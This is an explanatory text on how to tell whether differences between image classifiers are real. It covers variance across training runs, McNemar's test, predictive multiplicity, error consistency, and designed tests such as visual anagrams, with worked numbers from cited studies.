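One run per algorithm is not enough to estimate the error from runs, because measuring spread takes at least two. Suppose the transformation has an effect of 0.12 on one algorithm's network and 0.02 on the other's. If the two networks' changes are unrelated, the error from images in this difference of 0.10 is about 0.013, so the difference looks much too large to be an accident. But if the standard deviation between runs is 0.05, two runs of the *same* algorithm will differ by more than 0.10 about 16% of the time.

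For a claim about two particular networks, only the error from images matters. McNemar's test is a simple way to check such a claim using only the networks' answers. It ignores the images on which both networks behave alike and compares the number on which only A's answer changes with the number on which only B's does. If these numbers are 12 and 60, the test statistic is (60 − 12)² / (60 + 12) = 32, far above the usual threshold of 3.84.

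### How much training runs really differ

Retraining the same network can change its accuracy on a test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times with different random numbers, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart. Most of this gap came from chance in which test images each run classified correctly. When Jordan split the test set in half, the quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

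Whether a run classified one picture correctly was also almost independent of whether it classified another correctly. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one difficult picture correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. Independence would mean that 22.0% of the runs got both right, and 21.8% did. After subtracting the variation that such independent errors produce, Jordan estimated that the runs' accuracies on an unlimited supply of similar pictures would have a standard deviation of 0.033 percentage points, compared with 0.15 on the test set.

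Testing a transformation requires more than one training run. Jordan also trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated this standard deviation separately for different kinds of pictures. It was 0.034 points for ordinary ImageNet photographs but 0.257 for a collection of sketches. Runs that perform equally well on familiar pictures can therefore differ on unfamiliar ones, and a transformation usually makes pictures less familiar.

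The spread can be very large for other kinds of behaviour. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small digit classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. For each of 100 test digits, a program then tried to prove that no change up to a certain small size could alter the classifier's answer. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points across the ten classifiers, while the share of digits with a successful proof averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points.

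The classifiers with many proofs on the first 50 digits also had many on the other 50, with a correlation above 0.96, so the differences were not due to the particular digits used. Each classifier had its own stable level of sensitivity to small changes, although the training recipe was the same. Comparing one network from each of two recipes could therefore easily show a large difference that has nothing to do with the recipes. On a second dataset, pictures of frost on Mars, the classifiers differed less and the correlation was much weaker. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) had earlier reported that the choice of random seed affects results on stress tests in computer vision, medical imaging and language processing, even when accuracy on ordinary tests stays the same.

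### Predictive multiplicity

Predictive multiplicity means that models with nearly equal accuracy give conflicting predictions on individual cases. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) compare a baseline model with all competing models of the same type whose error rate is at most ε higher. They define ambiguity as the share of cases on which at least one competing model contradicts the baseline, and discrepancy as the largest share on which any single competing model does.

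In their example, 100 cases form four groups of 25. The best possible linear classifier gets three groups right, an accuracy of 75%. Four classifiers achieve this, each wrong on a different group. Any two of them disagree on the 50 cases that one or the other gets wrong, so discrepancy is 50%. One of the four gets each case wrong, so ambiguity is 100%.

Two classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so discrepancy is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus ε. If the baseline's error rate is 5% and ε is 1%, discrepancy is at most 11%. Marx and colleagues also measured both quantities for linear models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. With an ε of 1%, discrepancy was over 17% and ambiguity was 44%.

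Image classifiers can also disagree when they differ only in the starting weights of their last layer. Lockfisch and colleagues trained 50 such networks for each of 20 combinations of a medical image dataset and an architecture. The share of images on which the 50 networks were not unanimous ranged from 1.2%, for blood cells, to 50%, for breast ultrasound, though the ultrasound figure comes from only 156 test images. The networks also weren't always as equal in accuracy as the paper's title suggests. A cautious comparison of accuracies found almost no significant differences, but on abdominal scans, the best network of one architecture differed significantly from 88% of the others under McNemar's test.

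Several measures describe a single picture instead of a whole dataset. Lockfisch and colleagues use the probability that two randomly chosen networks agree. If 40 of 50 networks answer "benign" and 10 "malignant", this is (40 × 39 + 10 × 9) / (50 × 49) = 0.67, which they then rescale so that the greatest possible disagreement is 0. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) lists others:

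| Measure | Definition | Value for confidences in "cat" of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise disagreement | Share of pairs of models with different answers | 0.5 |
| Prediction range | Highest confidence minus lowest | 0.6 |
| Prediction variance | Average squared distance from the mean confidence | 0.05 |
| Local discrepancy | Share of answers on slightly altered copies that contradict a reference model's answer on the original | Needs further predictions |

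These measures give a baseline for comparing two algorithms. If networks from algorithm 1 disagree with networks from algorithm 2 on 6% of pictures, but two networks from algorithm 1 also disagree with each other on 6%, the disagreements alone are no evidence that the algorithms differ. Networks can also agree and still be wrong, as Lockfisch and colleagues found with chest X-rays that all the networks got wrong in the same way.

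Agreement also depends on accuracy, so it needs a correction. Error consistency, a common measure, counts how often two classifiers are both right or both wrong and compares this with what independent classifiers would achieve:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent classifiers with 90% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pictures. If they agree in this way on 91%, κ is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with equal accuracies, a κ of 0.5 corresponds to one classifier copying half of the other's results and getting the rest right or wrong independently.

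Klein and colleagues also calculated error bars by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new sample of the same size from the existing pictures, allowing repeats, and recalculating κ, thousands of times over. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, which was still about 0.2 wide with 400 pictures. When they applied the method to a well-known comparison of 52 vision models with people, the gap between models and people remained, but many differences between models were not significant. They recommend at least 1,000 pictures per classifier. Bootstrapping over pictures works equally well for the effect of a transformation, but it doesn't measure the variation between training runs.

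### Predicting where models will disagree

If we can predict which pictures will make models disagree, the disagreements are not pure accidents. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* tests whether one model's representation of a picture can be used to predict how much other models' representations will differ. Its three main models are CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained on labelled photographs.

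Each model uses its own representation to find the 50 pictures in the ImageNet training set most similar to a given picture. A model's agreement score for that picture is the share of its 50 neighbours that another model also finds, averaged over the other models. If CLIP shares 20 neighbours with DINOv2 and 10 with the transformer, its score is (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.3. A small network then learns to predict this score from CLIP's representation alone.

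On new ImageNet pictures, the correlation between predicted and measured agreement was between 0.708 and 0.746, depending on which of the three models supplied the representation. This may be partly because that model's neighbours also enter into the score. When CLIP's representation was used to predict agreement among three other models, the correlation fell to 0.578, explaining about a third of the variation.

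The predictor also worked less well on unfamiliar pictures. Its correlations on nine other datasets ranged from 0.405 for satellite photographs to 0.661 for aircraft. On ImageNet pictures with added noise, the correlation was 0.726 with the weakest noise and 0.394 with the strongest.

Some pictures therefore tend to divide models in general. A search for disagreement between A and B may simply find these pictures. Testing a third and fourth classifier would help show this, because they would disagree with A and B, and with each other, on the same pictures. But the study measures the overlap of neighbours, and two models with different neighbours can still choose the same class. Predicted disagreement correlated only weakly with the errors of classifiers built on CLIP (average rank correlation 0.21). The predictor estimates only how much models differ, so it can help narrow down where to look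 for a distinguishing transformation but can't identify the transformation.

### Designing the transformation in advance

One can avoid the problems of searching by starting with a hypothesis, designing a transformation that tests it, and only then running the classifiers. This way, only one hypothesis is tested, and the classifiers' outputs don't influence which pictures are chosen. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* to test whether networks recognize objects by the arrangement of their parts.

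A visual anagram is a pair of pictures made of the same 16 square pieces, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. Doshi and colleagues used a diffusion model to make 72 such pairs from nine kinds of animals. At each step, the model estimates the noise in both arrangements, each with its own animal as the target. The program then moves the pieces of the second estimate back into the order of the first and adds the two estimates, so that the finished pieces can form either animal.

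Rearranging the pieces changes the animal but leaves the content of each piece the same. A classifier that only collects local details, such as patches of fur, has little to tell the two pictures apart. The score is the share of pairs in which a network recognizes both animals, and random guessing would achieve 1/81, or about 1.2%. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 networks, including these:

| Network | Training | Pairs recognized | ImageNet accuracy |
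|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Pictures with text | 77.8% | 75.0% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Pictures without labels | 61.1% | 84.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled photographs | 23.6% | 76.4% |
| ResNet50 | Labelled photographs | 16.7% | Not stated |
| BagNets (three versions) | Labelled photographs | 1.4% to 5.5% | 41.4% to 61.3% |

The most striking comparison is between SigLIP and the ordinary ViT, which have the same type of architecture and almost the same accuracy. SigLIP recognized both animals in 56 of the 72 pairs and the ViT in 17, a gap of more than seven standard errors even with so few pairs. Training on stylized pictures or adversarial examples, which makes networks prefer shape over texture in other tests, had little effect on the score.

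Doshi and colleagues included BagNets, which can only use regions up to 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, as a control in case the seams between pieces revealed the animal. The BagNets scored near chance, so very local cues at the seams aren't enough to identify it. A network that can follow a seam over a longer distance might still use it, and BagNets are also weaker classifiers in general.

In a more direct test, Doshi and colleagues restricted the middle layers of DINOv2 so that each part of the picture could exchange information only with nearby parts, and the score fell sharply. When they blocked only the nearby connections, the score hardly changed. The network therefore seems to rely on relations between distant parts.

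The difference between SigLIP and the ViT could also come from the style of the images. The anagrams imitate paintings in black on a grey background, and SigLIP has probably seen far more paintings than a network trained on ImageNet photographs. Testing both on ordinary paintings from the same generator would show how much of the gap comes from style. A low score also does not prove that a network ignores arrangement, since a network can miss a pair by giving two different wrong answers. The share of pairs for which it gives both images the same answer would measure invariance better.

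A designed test can only find differences that someone has thought of. Probably nobody had guessed that random cropping makes networks associate cobwebs with spiders before ModelDiff grouped the pictures. It therefore works well to use a search to suggest a hypothesis and then a designed test on new pictures to check it.

### What could pass every check

A consistent effect may not have the cause its discoverer names. In the Waterbirds comparison, more training runs would give a more precise estimate of the difference between the two groups, but would not show whether pre-training or the learning rate caused it.

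A systematic difference can also be attributed to the wrong feature. Suppose a classifier reacts to bright spots, not to yellow. On a standard screen, pure yellow has about 93% of the brightness of white and pure blue about 7%, so a yellow patch would raise the classifier's confidence and a blue one would not. The effect would appear on new images and in every training run, and it would grow with the size of the patch. Real photographs of yellow birds would seem to confirm that the classifier reacts to yellow, since yellow feathers are bright. A third classifier trained on the same photographs might well react the same way. A pale grey patch as bright as the yellow one would reveal the mistake, but only someone who had thought of brightness would include it.
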